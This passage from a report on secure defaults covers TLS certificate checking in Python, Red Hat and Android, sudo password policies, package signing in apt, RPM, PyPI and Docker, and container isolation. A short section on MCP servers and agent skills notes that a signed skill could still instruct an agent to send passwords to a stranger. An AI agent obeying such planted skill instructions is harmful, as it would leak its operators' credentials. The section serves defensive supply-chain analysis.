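Red Hat switched the main system on 1 August 2017 with advisory RHSA-2017:1868 (2017), more than two and a half years after the upstream release. Other distributions also waited. *Issues in Python TLS* (Coghlan, 2016) replies to the Python developer Benjamin Peterson, who had written that many distributions, Ubuntu in particular, left the check off in their stable versions to avoid breaking existing programs.

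During the delay, Red Hat gave administrators a way to test certificate checking. Release 7.3 added the environment variable, which could turn checking on or off, so an administrator could turn it on for one program, see whether anything failed, and then turn it on for the whole machine. When the default changed in 2017, the update turned on checking for machines set to follow Red Hat's default. Only machines where administrators had explicitly disabled checking kept the old behaviour.

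The narrowest opt-out did not work everywhere at first. Six weeks after the switch, Theys (2017) reported a problem with the per-connection setting, which upstream Python 2.7.9 supported, in one of Red Hat's Python modules. Red Hat closed the report in April 2018. When a narrow opt-out doesn't work, someone with one faulty server has to use a broader one.

By 2017, both upstream Python and one of its most cautious distributors had shipped with certificate checking on by default. These records don't show how many administrators left it on, but Android provides better evidence on that.

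### Whether Android developers kept the defaults

Android has long checked certificates correctly unless an app's developer replaces the check with other code. Google added two stricter defaults. Android 7 (2016) stopped apps from trusting certificate authorities that the phone's user had added, and Android 9 (2018) blocked unencrypted web connections. Developers can loosen both defaults in a configuration file, either for every server or for named ones.

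Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, collected 1,335,322 free apps and found 99,212 with such a configuration file. Of those, 88.87% had settings weaker than the defaults. This figure excludes the more than 92% of apps that had no file, and most developers who write one want to change something. Most of the weakening involved allowing unencrypted connections again and had nothing to do with certificates.

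The study's other counts give a better estimate of how many developers kept each default:

| Default | Apps it applied to | Apps that loosened it | Share that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust in authorities added by the user | 1,098,479 | 8,606 | 99% |
| No unencrypted connections | 565,910 | About 240,000 to 258,000 | 54% to 58% |

The second row combines two ways of opting out. Oltrogge and colleagues found 84,060 apps that allowed unencrypted connections through the configuration file and 174,369 that did so through an older setting elsewhere in the app. Some apps may have used both, so the row gives a range. Counting only the configuration file would suggest that 85% of apps kept the default, which makes it look far more successful than it was.

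The gap between the two rows fits the idea that people keep defaults that cause them little trouble. Few apps need to trust a certificate authority that a user has added, but many contacted at least one server without encryption. But some apps opted out without an apparent need. The researchers found 8,935 apps with an exception for a server that also accepted encrypted connections. Some of those servers may have added encryption after the developer wrote the exception, but in other cases the developer probably never checked.

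Developers also chose broader exceptions than they needed. Of the 84,060 apps that used the file to allow unencrypted connections, 68% allowed them for every server. Some developers copied a ready-made broad exception. The documentation for MoPub, an advertising library, included a sample that allowed unencrypted connections everywhere except to `example.com`, and 1,609 apps contained this sample with the placeholder unchanged.

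An app that keeps the default settings may still fail to check certificates, because Google kept the older programming interfaces and custom code can override the defaults. Oltrogge and colleagues ran an automated code checker on 15,000 randomly chosen apps and found faulty certificate-checking code in 5,511, or 37%. The tool could not detect whether an app ever ran the faulty code, so the share of apps open to attack may be lower. It also stopped after ten minutes on each app, so it may have missed problems in complex ones. A 2012 study found such flaws in 8% of 13,500 apps, but it used a different tool, so the two figures don't show that the flaws became more common.

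Google Play, Google's app store, is the kind of gatekeeper that Python lacked. It used this power in two ways, with very different results. From August 2018, it required new apps to target Android 8 or later, and a year later it raised the minimum to Android 9. Each requirement extended to updates of existing apps three months after it took effect for new ones. An app gets a version's stricter defaults only if it targets that version, so these rules ended an old app's exemption when its developer next published an update.

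Google Play had also announced in 2016 and 2017 that it would block apps with faulty checking code. Oltrogge and colleagues tested this by submitting 18 variants of such code, and the store accepted 16. It rejected an app that ignored every certificate error when displaying web pages, but accepted the same code when it was placed behind a debugging switch. The rule about Android versions was easy to enforce because an app declares its target version, whereas recognising faulty code requires analysis that the store was evidently not doing well.

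### How much had compliance already become cheaper?

Before Python began checking certificates by default, browser warnings had already pushed many owners of public websites to fix bad ones. Coghlan made this point in the 2014 debate, describing Python as a follower on the public internet.

The contrast with mail supports this explanation. The same developers of the same library turned the check on for web connections but left it off for mail, citing the state of the servers' certificates. This comparison leaves fewer other differences to account for than one between separate projects. However, it cannot separate the effect of low disruption from that of pressure by a gatekeeper, because browsers were responsible for both.

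Free certificates came too late to explain the earlier switches. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates automatically, opened to the public in December 2015, thirteen years after curl changed its default and a year after Python did. It may have made the later steps easier, including Red Hat's switch in 2017 and Android's block on unencrypted connections in 2018, which required servers to have a certificate.

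Browsers and free certificates did little for private networks. A public authority can't certify a name that exists only inside one company, and staff can click through a browser's warning. The remaining burden therefore fell mainly on organisations with internal servers and old equipment, many of them customers of distributors like Red Hat. This helps explain why a change that was easy for most users took years to reach some of them.

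Lower compliance costs don't change a default by themselves, either. Mail servers can use the same free certificates as websites, so the original reason for leaving mail out of Python's change has probably weakened a good deal since 2014. Python still doesn't check mail servers' certificates by default.

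## Case history: sudo and passwordless administrator rights

Unlike certificate checks, which rarely interrupt anyone, sudo's password prompt can interrupt an administrator many times a day. This makes sudo a test of how a secure default fares when complying takes effort.

On Linux, the root account controls the whole machine, while ordinary accounts cannot install software or change system files. A person who types `sudo` before a command asks to run that one command as root, or as another user they name. The program looks for a matching rule in a file called sudoers and rejects the request if it finds none.

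### How a rule works

The manual for Sudo (2025) sums up a rule as "who where = (as_whom) what". One of its examples reads:

`dgb boulder = (operator) /bin/ls, (root) /bin/kill, /usr/bin/lprm`

| Part | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who | `dgb` | The rule applies to the user dgb |
| Where | `boulder` | It works only on the machine called boulder, so several machines can share one file |
| As whom | `(operator)`, then `(root)` | Each name applies to the commands after it, until another name replaces it |
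| Which command | The three paths | dgb may list files as operator, and stop programs or cancel print jobs as root |

Suppose dgb types `sudo /bin/kill 4121` on boulder to stop a frozen program. The rule matches, so sudo prompts for dgb's own password and runs the command as root. The same command fails on any other machine. `sudo /bin/ls` also fails, because sudo runs commands as root unless the user names another account, and the rule lets dgb run `/bin/ls` only as operator.

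Sudo prompts for a password to check that the person typing owns the account and hasn't just found an unlocked screen. The password doesn't limit what the command does afterwards. Once someone has entered it, sudo doesn't prompt again for five minutes, counted separately for each terminal session. Distributors can change this period, and the sudo manual in Debian 11 gives it as 15 minutes.

An administrator can remove the password prompt by putting the tag `NOPASSWD` before a command. The exemption can cover one command, everything one user runs through sudo, or every user on the machine.

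### Upstream leaves the choice to distributors

The sample rules file that sudo's developers supply has only one active rule, which lets root run anything. The file also includes four alternatives, all switched off. Two give full rights to the wheel group, one requiring a password and the other not. A third gives full rights to the sudo group. The last lets anyone use sudo if they know the password of the account they want to act as.

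The default sudo policy is about as strict as a default can be. It gives ordinary users no administrator rights, so a distributor that wants them to use sudo has to choose a rule for them.

Most of the distributors compared here chose to have sudo ask for the user's own password. According to Ubuntu's *User management*, the first user created during installation belongs to the sudo group, which has full rights. The rules file from CentOS, a close relative of Fedora, gives the same rights to the wheel group and leaves the passwordless version of that rule disabled.

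The Debian Wiki says that Debian has a separate root account with its own password by default. Debian's *user-setup.xml* (2025) explains that if the person installing the system leaves that password blank, the installer disables the root account and installs sudo instead.

openSUSE took another route. As Hollmann (2023), in *Sudo announcement*, explained, it traditionally let any user run sudo by entering root's password. An intruder who learned one user's password could not become root with it, but everyone who administered the machine had to share a secret.

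In November 2022, after a user asked for the same behaviour as other distributions, sudo in openSUSE's rolling release began asking for the user's own password. This works only for users authorised by a rule, and existing users had never needed one. People who had never edited sudo's rules could no longer use it, and the maintainers withdrew the change. openSUSE's *Test enhancement* explains that automated testing missed the problem because the sudo test began by writing its own rules, so it never tried the ones that shipped.

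A year later, Hollmann announced optional packages that let members of the wheel or sudo group use their own password. Everyone else could still use the root password, so nobody would lose access. SUSE's *Configuring Superuser Privileges with sudo* (2026) describes this arrangement as the policy in version 16 of the company's server system, whose installer adds the first user to wheel.

| System | Who has full rights through sudo | Password |
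|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | First user | Their own |
| Debian with no root password | First user | Their own |
| CentOS | Members of wheel | Their own |
| openSUSE, traditionally | Any user | Root's |
| SUSE server 16 | Members of wheel, including the first user | Their own |
| SUSE server 16 | Everyone else | Root's |
| Ubuntu cloud images | Default user | None |

Machines upgraded from version 15 of SUSE's server system may still have the old rules file, which takes precedence over the new one. SUSE recommends deleting the old file if nobody has changed it. The old file works like a legacy exemption, although its precedence comes from the order in which sudo looks for its files.

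openSUSE moved towards the common arrangement without a gatekeeper forcing it to. Its first attempt failed because of breakage, and the second succeeded after the developers kept the old route open. Even then, the change surprised some people. In *Did the policy change for sudo to ask for the user password?*, a forum user was puzzled to find that their ordinary account could now run privileged commands.

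### Why cloud images ask for no password

In the Ubuntu bug report *cannot sudo, prompted for password on 12.04 Windows Azure*, the cloud image (a template for rented servers) contains a rule that lets a user called `ubuntu` run any command without a password. According to a comment beside the rule, this default user "needs passwordless sudo functionality".

The report shows what happens when no such rule covers the user. The new server's user was called `smoser`, but the rule still named `ubuntu`, so sudo asked for a password and the user was stuck.

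Cloud server users often have no password to enter, because they log in with an SSH key, a file on their own computer that proves who they are. Cloud-init is a program that sets up new cloud servers, and an example in its documentation, *Configure users and groups*, combines a locked password with a passwordless sudo rule. Akamai's *Use Cloud-Init to Manage Users on New Servers* notes that creating a password would leave a scrambled copy of it in the set-up file, where it is harder to protect.

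Automation is the other reason. A script that updates a hundred servers overnight can't answer a password prompt unless someone has programmed it to, and scripts that answer prompts break easily. When Ubuntu adopted a version of sudo with a differently worded prompt, scripts waiting for the old wording timed out, according to Ubuntu's *System utility replacements*.

Togaware's *SUDO No Password* (2021) says that people consider passwordless sudo safe when SSH keys are the only way to log in. Requiring keys is a reasonable defense against strangers guessing passwords, but a weaker one against malicious code already running under the default user's account, which can become root without any further check.

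Here, a prompt can stop the work altogether, not just delay it by a few seconds as in the decision rule from the theory section. Even an operator who takes the risk seriously therefore has reason to remove the prompt.

### Raspberry Pi OS turns the prompt on

Raspberry Pi makes small, cheap computers, and many owners run them without a screen or keyboard. Its operating system is based on Debian, but it had always let regular users run sudo without a password. In April 2026, version 6.2 ended this for new installations.

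People who use sudo on a new installation now have to enter their own password, and some desktop settings also open a password box. They then don't have to enter it again for five minutes. A switch called "Admin Password" turns off the password requirement for both the terminal and the desktop. Existing installations also get the switch, but stay passwordless unless the owner turns the prompt on.

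Simon Long, the engineer who wrote the announcement, cited the growing threat of cybercrime. He explained that anyone with access to the computer could act as administrator from a regular account. heise's *Raspberry Pi OS 6.2* noted that this included intruders. Long acknowledged that extra security always inconveniences some legitimate users, but expected many people not to notice this change.

Some of the people who replied noticed this immediately. One user logged in only with SSH keys held on a hardware device and had no password on the account. They now had to create a password, restore passwordless sudo and delete the password again. Otherwise the machine would keep a login method they considered less secure than their keys. The new default therefore required the most effort on machines like cloud servers, which have essentially the same set-up and gain the least from a password.

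Several people asked for the choice to appear in Raspberry Pi Imager, the program that prepares a new installation. A switch that owners can reach only after logging in doesn't help much with a machine that has to work unattended from its first start.

Another user ran many single-purpose machines and expected to rework scripts on each one. They also worried about beginners who copy commands from old tutorials, and would have preferred a warning first. Some of the user's machines had run since 2013 with little more than package updates, which shows how long an exemption for older systems can last.

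A third objection was that frequent prompts teach people to choose weak passwords. The user suggested replacing the password prompt with a confirmation window, as in Windows. Others replied that people click through such windows without reading them, and one had seen experienced administrators damage their systems that way.

The prompt also had faults. One user had turned it off but still had to enter a password whenever they opened or closed the settings. Long said an update had fixed this, though the user had to join another group before the fix worked. Another user reported that the program sometimes opened anyway when the password box was closed.

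Many replies were favourable, often because other Linux systems already worked this way. Long told one angry user that existing machines would not change. That exemption probably prevented many more complaints.

### Why lists of permitted commands are hard to write

Limiting sudo to the commands a person needs, as least privilege suggests, can still give that person full root access, because many programs can start other programs. If a rule lets someone run a text editor as root, and the editor can open a shell, that person can do anything root can. Allowing an interpreter is no safer, because it runs whatever code the user gives it. An agent's allow rule for an interpreter has the same weakness.

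The manual for sudo warns that so many programs offer a way to a shell that restricting users to the rest is "often unworkable". It describes several partial remedies:

- The `NOEXEC` tag tries to stop a permitted program from starting others. The program still runs as root, though, so it may be able to overwrite important files.
- The `INTERCEPT` tag checks each program that a permitted one starts. Some software fails under it, and it can't stop a shell from reading or changing sensitive files by itself.
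- `sudoedit` avoids running the editor as root. The user edits a temporary copy with their ordinary rights, and sudo then puts the result in place.

The last remedy is the strongest because it grants permission to change one file instead of permission to run a general-purpose program. But someone has to design a tool like this for each task.

Permitting everything except a few dangerous commands doesn't work either. The rule identifies a command by its location, so a user with broad rights can run the same program from somewhere else. The manual calls such exclusions "advisory at best".

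Wildcards, symbols that stand for any text, cause subtler mistakes. One rule in the manual appears to let operators read only a set of log files, but they can also add the name of an unrelated, confidential file, because sudo treats everything after the command as one string. Another example, meant to let a user change other people's passwords, also permits an extra option on many systems, which the rule's author may not have wanted.

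These problems help explain why distributors let administrators run any command through sudo. Without a dependable list of permitted commands, the password is often the only check between an administrator's account and full control of the machine. The same problems affect opt-outs, because removing the password requirement for one command is a narrow exception only if that command can do little.

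### What sudo-rs changed on Ubuntu

Ubuntu became the first major distribution to make sudo-rs its default in version 25.10. The non-profit Trifecta Tech Foundation develops this replacement for sudo in Rust, a language designed to prevent common memory errors. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about sudo-rs* cites a flaw that was in the original from 2011 to 2021 and could give an attacker with limited access full control. The developers also left out rarely used features. Their program has about 15,000 lines of working code, compared with over 180,000 in the original.

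The switch didn't alter the main choice. Both programs read the same rules file, and both accept rules that waive the password. But Trifecta Tech Foundation's *sudo-rs 0.2.12* and the change log Trifecta Tech Foundation's *sudo-rs 0.2.13* (2026) list differences in what administrators can loosen or tighten:

| Feature | Original sudo | sudo-rs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing most of the user's environment settings before a command runs | On, but optional | Always on |
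| Sharing one grace period between terminals | Optional | Unavailable |
| Wildcards in a command's arguments | Allowed | Only as the final argument, since March 2026 |
| E-mailing an administrator about unauthorised attempts | Available | Unavailable |
| Checking programs that a permitted program starts | Available | Unavailable |
| Showing a symbol for each password character typed | Off | On since March 2026 |

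The first three differences remove ways to weaken sudo or write a faulty rule, while the next two remove protections. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *SUDOERS(5)* lists a grace period of 15 minutes, three times the original project's figure, so the grace period didn't become stricter overall.

The replies to Ubuntu's *Sudo-rs is now default for Questing Quokka* show both effects. One user had set the grace period never to expire and to cover every terminal. Sudo-rs rejected both settings, and the user concluded that Ubuntu had switched too early. Another user went back to the original sudo because they wanted e-mails about failed attempts, and also complained that the sudo-rs error message showed the administrators' addresses to anyone who tried sudo.

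Other software broke as well. Developers of Cockpit, a server management tool, reported in a reply to *Adopting sudo-rs By Default in Ubuntu 25.10* that Cockpit didn't work on the new release because sudo-rs lacked one option. Trifecta added that option in December 2025.

Ubuntu kept the original program installed and published a command for switching back, but advised against using it. The command affects the whole machine, so someone who switches back for one missing feature also loses the new program's protection against memory errors.

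### Do operators keep the prompt?

Most of the general-purpose distributions compared here now prompt administrators for a password by default. Cloud images typically give administrators passwordless sudo, for reasons that apply to most of their users.

It is much less clear whether operators keep the password prompt. Neither the distributors' documentation nor Raspberry Pi's announcement gives a figure for how many turn it off. The complaints show that some do, but people content with a default have little reason to comment on it.

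A good measurement would need sudoers files from a representative sample of working machines. These are harder to collect than the Android apps in the previous case. Anyone could download the apps, but ordinary users usually can't read the sudoers file on their own system. Researchers could search for published configurations, but these would over-represent people who had changed their configuration.

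Counting `NOPASSWD` rules would also miss some opt-outs. The Ubuntu user whose grace period never expired did not need such a rule, because after they entered their password once, sudo did not require it again until the machine restarted.

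## Case history: package signing

A package is a file that contains a program or library ready to install. Anyone who can alter it on the way to a computer can run code there, and a signature lets the installer detect the change. A successful signature check is silent, like a certificate check and unlike sudo's password prompt, so operators have little reason to turn it off. But someone has to make the signature, and that work can fall on one distributor or on hundreds of thousands of authors.

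### What a signature proves

A signer has two mathematically linked keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Signing and checking work like this:

1. The signer computes the package's digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. The signer uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature and publishes it with the package.
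3. The user's installer computes the digest of the file it received.
4. The installer uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that digest. If someone altered the file or signed it with a different key, the test fails.

A successful signature check shows that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact file, but not who that person is. An attacker can create a new key pair, label it with a well-known developer's name and sign a malicious package. The installer therefore needs a trustworthy source for the public key.

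Under catalogue signing, a distributor collects packages and signs a list of them. The user needs only the distributor's key, which can come with the operating system. Under author signing, each author signs their own packages, so a user who installs packages from fifty authors needs fifty keys and a reason to trust each one.

Author signing offers stronger protection than registry signing. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a registry signs packages itself, users can't detect malicious changes made while the registry was handling them. An author's signature would reveal those changes.

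### apt and the signed catalogue

Debian, Ubuntu and related systems install software with a program called apt. It downloads packages from repositories, often through mirrors, which are copies of the main server on other organisations' machines.

Debian's *apt-secure* describes how a package is authenticated between the maintainer's upload and the user's installation. A Debian maintainer signs each upload, and the archive accepts it only if the signing key is on a list of maintainers' keys. The archive then removes that signature and records the package's digest in a file called Packages. It records the digests of all the Packages files in another file, Release, and signs Release. When apt installs a package, it checks the signature on Release, then uses the recorded digests to check the Packages file and the package itself.

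Debian therefore requires its authors to sign, but only the archive needs their keys. A new installation already contains the archive's own key, so users of the standard repositories don't need to do anything.

The signature protects against tampering on the network or at a mirror. It doesn't help if an attacker takes over the main server or steals the archive's key. It also can't show that a package is harmless, and Debian warns that trusting an archive means trusting the person who maintains it.

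apt has checked signatures since version 0.6, but it took much longer to refuse unsigned repositories by default. While testing version 1.1, its developers postponed the refusal to make the change "less disruptive", according to Debian's change log. They planned to restore it after the next Debian release.

When APT's developers began to enforce repository signing, they treated two similar commands differently. The `apt` command, which people type by hand, began to refuse unsigned repositories. The older `apt-get`, which many scripts use, only displayed a warning and two notices. In December 2015, a developer explained on Debian's mailing list that this gave people with imperfect set-ups some time to adapt, and that there had been few complaints.

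Kalnischkies's *forbid insecure repositories by default expect in apt-get* then extended the refusal to other programs built on apt's code, including graphical ones. He exempted `apt-get` because a sudden change might break too many scripts. That exemption ended with version 1.5, which Debian's *Call for testing* (2017) offered to volunteers that June.

Apt's developers distinguished uses where a person was probably watching from those where a script might stop, rather than exempting old installations. Even during the transition, `apt-get` by default rejected any repository that had once been signed but no longer was. This protected users in the situation most likely to indicate an attack, while repositories that had never been signed kept working.

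The opt-outs are narrow as well. An operator can accept one unsigned repository with `allow-insecure=yes`, without affecting the others. `apt-get` still asks for confirmation before installing a package from it, and accepting a repository that has lost its signature requires a separate setting. A machine-wide switch also exists, but Debian says it will eventually remove all the options that force apt to accept unsigned repositories.

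The distribution is the gatekeeper here, since it controls both the main archive and the program that downloads from it. Its archive maintainers do most of the signing work for everyone else. The refusal created new work mainly for people who ran their own unsigned repositories. They now have to sign the Release file whenever its contents change, which takes two commands, and get their public key to users safely. The second task is harder, because a user who fetches the key over an insecure connection may receive an attacker's key instead.

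### RPM makes signatures compulsory

Fedora, Red Hat and SUSE use a different package system, RPM. Each package has its own signature, but the distributor does the signing, so users still need only a few keys.

According to Fedora's *Enforcing signature checking by default*, RPM 4 and earlier versions verified a signature if they could but never required one, so an attacker could get past the check by removing the signature. Most users had other protection because yum and dnf, which download packages and pass them to RPM, had required signatures by default since Fedora began. The gap mattered to people who ran `rpm` directly on a downloaded file.

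By default, RPM 6 requires a package to have both a correct digest and a signature from a key that the machine already trusts. According to RPM's draft release notes, it also no longer relies on several obsolete cryptographic methods by default. As a result, it can't verify packages built with RPM versions before 4.14.0 unless someone changes the settings.

Fedora 43 adopted RPM 6 but kept the old, looser behaviour. Panu Matilainen, who was responsible for the change, explained in Red Hat's *RPM 6.0* (2025) that the necessary code had arrived too late in the release cycle and that his team was also busy with post-quantum cryptography. The delay came mostly from a lack of staff time, whereas distributors had held back Python's certificate check to protect existing programs.

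Fedora's developers turned enforcement on in February 2026, in a development version of Fedora 45, and promised in the change log to "make it easy to flip back" (Fedora, 2026). In September, *Announcing Fedora Linux 45 Beta* (Moloney, 2026) listed the requirement among the release's main changes. The final version came out on 3 November, and *Fedora 45* (MoldAndLimeHoney, 2026) included signature checking in a summary of what was new.

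Fedora expected the change to have no effect on an average system that installs packages only from repositories. The burden falls on people who build packages themselves, and Fedora expected the change to disrupt some working methods that RPM's developers had never heard of. To reduce that burden, RPM 6 can sign local builds automatically after a one-time set-up. The signing key has no password, so malicious code running in the builder's account could probably sign packages too.

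Operators can also skip the check for one command with `--nosignature`, for one repository with `gpgcheck=0`, or for the whole machine by editing a configuration file. Neither Fedora's records nor Debian's show how many operators use these opt-outs.

### Author signing on PyPI

PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, has no equivalent of Debian's maintainers, who vet each other's identities. For years it let authors attach signatures made with PGP, a system for encrypting and signing files, but it didn't require them. Authors made their own keys and could publish the public halves on key servers, which are searchable directories of keys. A user who wanted to check a package had to find the right key and decide whether it belonged to the author.

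*Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reported that package authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures over three years, using 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys weren't on any major key server, and nearly half of the rest had expired or had no valid information about their owner. Only 36% of the keys could support a meaningful check. Even if those keys had made every signature, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded.

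PyPI began ignoring uploaded PGP signatures in May 2023. It didn't return an error message, so release scripts kept working, but an author who missed the announcement might have believed that the signatures were still reaching users.

PyPI's removal of GPG signature support mostly confirmed a long decline. In a discussion on Python's forum, *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant recalled finding signatures on 4% of uploads in 2016. They also said that nobody working seriously on PyPI's security had considered PGP part of the solution for at least a decade.

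Others regretted losing it. A contributor to OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, said that Linux distributors used the project's signatures to check files they had downloaded from PyPI. OpenStack published these signatures elsewhere, and the distributors knew where to look. Author signing can work between a few expert organisations that already know each other, but most people who install a Python package do not know its author.

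### What a mandate changes

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared PyPI with three other registries: Maven Central for Java packages, Docker Hub for container images and Hugging Face for AI models. They examined packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. They sampled Maven Central at random because almost everything there had a signature to download and check.

The table gives their results for 2023. The last column combines the previous two to show how many items overall had a signature that passed.

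| Registry | Signing required? | Items signed | Signatures that passed | Items with a signature that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Yes | 97.1% | 72.9% | About 71% |
| Docker Hub | No | 1.0% | 100% | 1% |
| PyPI | No | 0.2% | 48.4% | About 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | No | 0.1% | 23.9% | About 0.01% |

PyPI's figure includes the months after it stopped accepting signatures, but its rate for the whole nine years was still only 1.2%.

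Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, ten years before the data begin, so the study can't show what happened when the rule took effect. But Maven Central and PyPI both used PGP, so the difficulty of the tools can't explain why nearly all authors signed on Maven Central and almost none did on PyPI. Maven Central waives the requirement for some packages it copies from other registries, which may account for most of the 3% of its items without signatures.

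The mandate did much less for the quality of signatures. More than a quarter of Maven Central's signatures failed in 2023. The most common cause was an expired key, which affected 15% of signatures, and the researchers couldn't find the public key for another 7%. A registry can require a signature at upload, but a useful signature also requires the author to maintain a key for years.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because Schorlemmer and colleagues counted an expired key as a failure even if it had been valid at the time of signing. But carelessness was common. Among Maven Central items whose keys had expired, about one in six were signed after the key's expiry date.

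Publicized security breaches had no visible effect on signing. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a company's software updates, led to new government rules but no detectable rise in signing on these registries. A breach of Docker Hub in April 2019 forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there hardly changed. Signing on Docker Hub did rise in early 2020, a few months after Docker's website began to show more information about images.

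On PyPI, signing fell after March 2018, when the registry removed signatures from its web pages. This suggests that a registry influences whether authors sign their packages even when it doesn't require them to. But Docker Hub's signing rate also changed significantly around that date, so PyPI's decision may not explain the whole fall.

### Why authors don't sign

Since 1999, researchers have studied how hard PGP is to use. Schorlemmer and colleagues cite work showing that PGP programs confuse people and that many users misunderstand what the public and private keys are for. Automation hasn't always helped. Two studies of encryption tools found no significant difference in usability between manual and automated ones.

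Schorlemmer and colleagues concluded that a package's first signature is the hardest. On Docker Hub, any given item had a 2.5% chance of being signed, but the chance rose to 88% if an earlier version of the same package had a signature. On PyPI, it rose from 1.3% to 43%.

Another possible explanation is that authors who sign once were more committed to security from the start. In that case, helping reluctant authors through the first signature might not lead them to sign again. The counts also don't distinguish authors who found signing too hard from those who thought nobody would check the signatures. The researchers recommended interviews and surveys to find out how much each factor matters.

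Package authors who expect nobody to check signatures have a good reason not to sign, because all the work falls on them and an unchecked signature protects no one. But users can't insist on signatures until most authors provide them. Ozment and Schechter described this circular problem.

### Docker Content Trust

Docker Hub had the best signatures, but almost no one checked them. Its signing system, Docker Content Trust, dates from 2015. Authors signed images with Docker's ordinary command-line tool, and a service called Notary stored and managed the cryptographic material. The tool blocked uploads of faulty signatures, which largely explains the perfect score.

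Good tools had solved the problem of faulty signatures, but checking was off by default. Unless users set `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST` to 1, Docker downloaded images without contacting Notary. When Docker (2025) announced that it would retire the system, fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads used it.

According to Docker (2026), the service will shut down completely on 8 December 2026. The company prepared with four-hour test outages, and in the first two it blocked only new signatures so that authors would notice before their users did. Only people who turned the feature on need to act, either by turning it off so they can keep downloading images or by setting up a replacement.

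Users can instead request an image by its digest, which guarantees that they get exactly the content they specified. The digest doesn't identify the publisher, so it helps only if the user got it from a reliable source. Docker also recommends two newer signing tools, Cosign and Notation, but points out that signing isn't enough by itself. Organisations that want to block unsigned images on their servers need another program to do so. Docker's own line of hardened images comes already signed, which again moves the work from many authors to one distributor.

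### Signing without keeping a key

Cosign belongs to Sigstore, an open-source project that removes the task at which so many PGP users failed. The author doesn't keep a key at all:

1. The author's computer, or the service that builds the package, creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. The author logs in through an existing account, such as one at GitHub. An automated build service can prove its identity without a person.
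3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the temporary key to that account and expires within minutes.
4. The software signs the package, adds a record to a public log and discards the private key.

A user later checks the signature, the certificate and the log, which shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. This spares the signer from protecting a private key for years and the user from looking up a public key on a server.

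The user still needs to know which account should have signed the package. Accepting any valid Sigstore certificate would be like skipping the host name check in TLS, since an attacker can get a valid certificate for their own account. Even with this check, an attacker who takes over the author's account can sign as the author.

A system called trusted publishing already gave PyPI information about which account to expect. A project's owner tells PyPI which code repository and automated build process may upload its packages. When that process runs, the build service confirms its identity and PyPI issues a short-lived upload credential, so the owner doesn't have to store a permanent one. PEP 740, a later proposal for PyPI, uses the same identity for attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from. The build process can produce them with Sigstore during an upload, without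 any work from the author on each release.

According to the Linux news site LWN, Seth Larson proposed dropping PGP signatures in favor of Sigstore and noted that PyPI, GitHub and npm, the main JavaScript registry, had already adopted it. Two drawbacks, according to LWN, are that Sigstore depends on a handful of companies to confirm people's identities and that anyone who has automated PGP checks has to rewrite them.

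A registry can adopt a signature scheme without installers checking the signatures. While PyPI was still adopting PEP 740, William Woodruff, who audited PyPI's PGP signatures, wrote in harporoeder's discussion thread *Removing PGP from PyPI (2023)* that the hard next step was to put verification "in client hands". He said this matters more than anything else in making a signature scheme useful. Until an installer checks attestations by default, they mainly help investigators and the few users who run a separate check.

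Turning that check on will be easier if most popular packages already have attestations. apt could refuse unsigned repositories because the main ones had been signed for years. If an installer refused every Python package without an attestation while many still lacked one, users would quickly look for a way to turn the check off.

### MCP servers and agent skills

People who extend an AI agent often install code from these same registries. A developer can publish an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, as a Python package on PyPI or as a container image on Docker Hub. Neither registry required signatures when Schorlemmer and colleagues studied them, so an operator who installs such a server with default settings can't assume that anyone has signed it.

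Agent skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs them. A developer can share them as ordinary files in a code repository, without using a package registry. No archive then vets the author or signs a catalogue, so the agent framework that loads the skill has to do any checking. The framework's developers would have to decide whose signatures to accept, as Debian does for its archive.

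A signature would stop someone from altering a skill between its author and the operator, but it wouldn't make the skill safe. A malicious author can sign a skill that tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger, just as a malicious package author can sign code that runs during installation. The signature would help the operator identify the account responsible, but the damage would still depend on what the framework lets the agent do.

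## Case history: container privileges

A container image is a ready-made copy of a program and the files it needs. The container's isolation settings determine what the program can do when it runs. Docker, the software that made containers popular, makes some of these settings strict by default and others loose. All of them have the same developers and users, so comparing them offers a clue to what makes a secure default practical.

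### What isolates a container

A container shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. A virtual machine has a kernel of its own, which puts another barrier in an attacker's way. Containers depend on restrictions that the shared kernel applies, and Linux has three main kinds:

- Namespaces limit what a program can see. A container gets its own list of running processes, its own network connections and its own view of the file system.
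- Capabilities divide root's power into about 40 separate permissions. One lets a program set the system clock, for example, and another lets it change the owner of any file.
- A system-call filter limits what a program can ask the kernel to do. Programs make system calls whenever they open a file or start another program. Linux's filter, seccomp, can reject every call that isn't on a list, which also keeps attackers away from flaws in the code behind those calls.

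The layers overlap in places. Frazelle's *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers* gives the example of mounting, which attaches another disk or directory to the file system. To do this from an ordinary Docker container, an attacker has to get past three layers: the program lacks the required capability, the system-call filter rejects the request, and so does a profile for AppArmor, a Linux module that confines programs to listed resources.

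The user namespace matters most here. Linux identifies users by number, and root is user 0. Without a user namespace, root inside a container is also user 0 on the host. With one, the kernel translates the numbers, so user 0 inside the container might be user 100000 on the host, where it has no special rights.

### Root, the privileged flag and the Docker socket

A process running as root inside a container normally has only some of root's capabilities. But an attacker who controls that process may be able to escape the container through a kernel flaw or a badly chosen shared directory. Kubernetes (2026), a project for running containers across many machines, warns that without a user namespace, the attacker is then root on the host.

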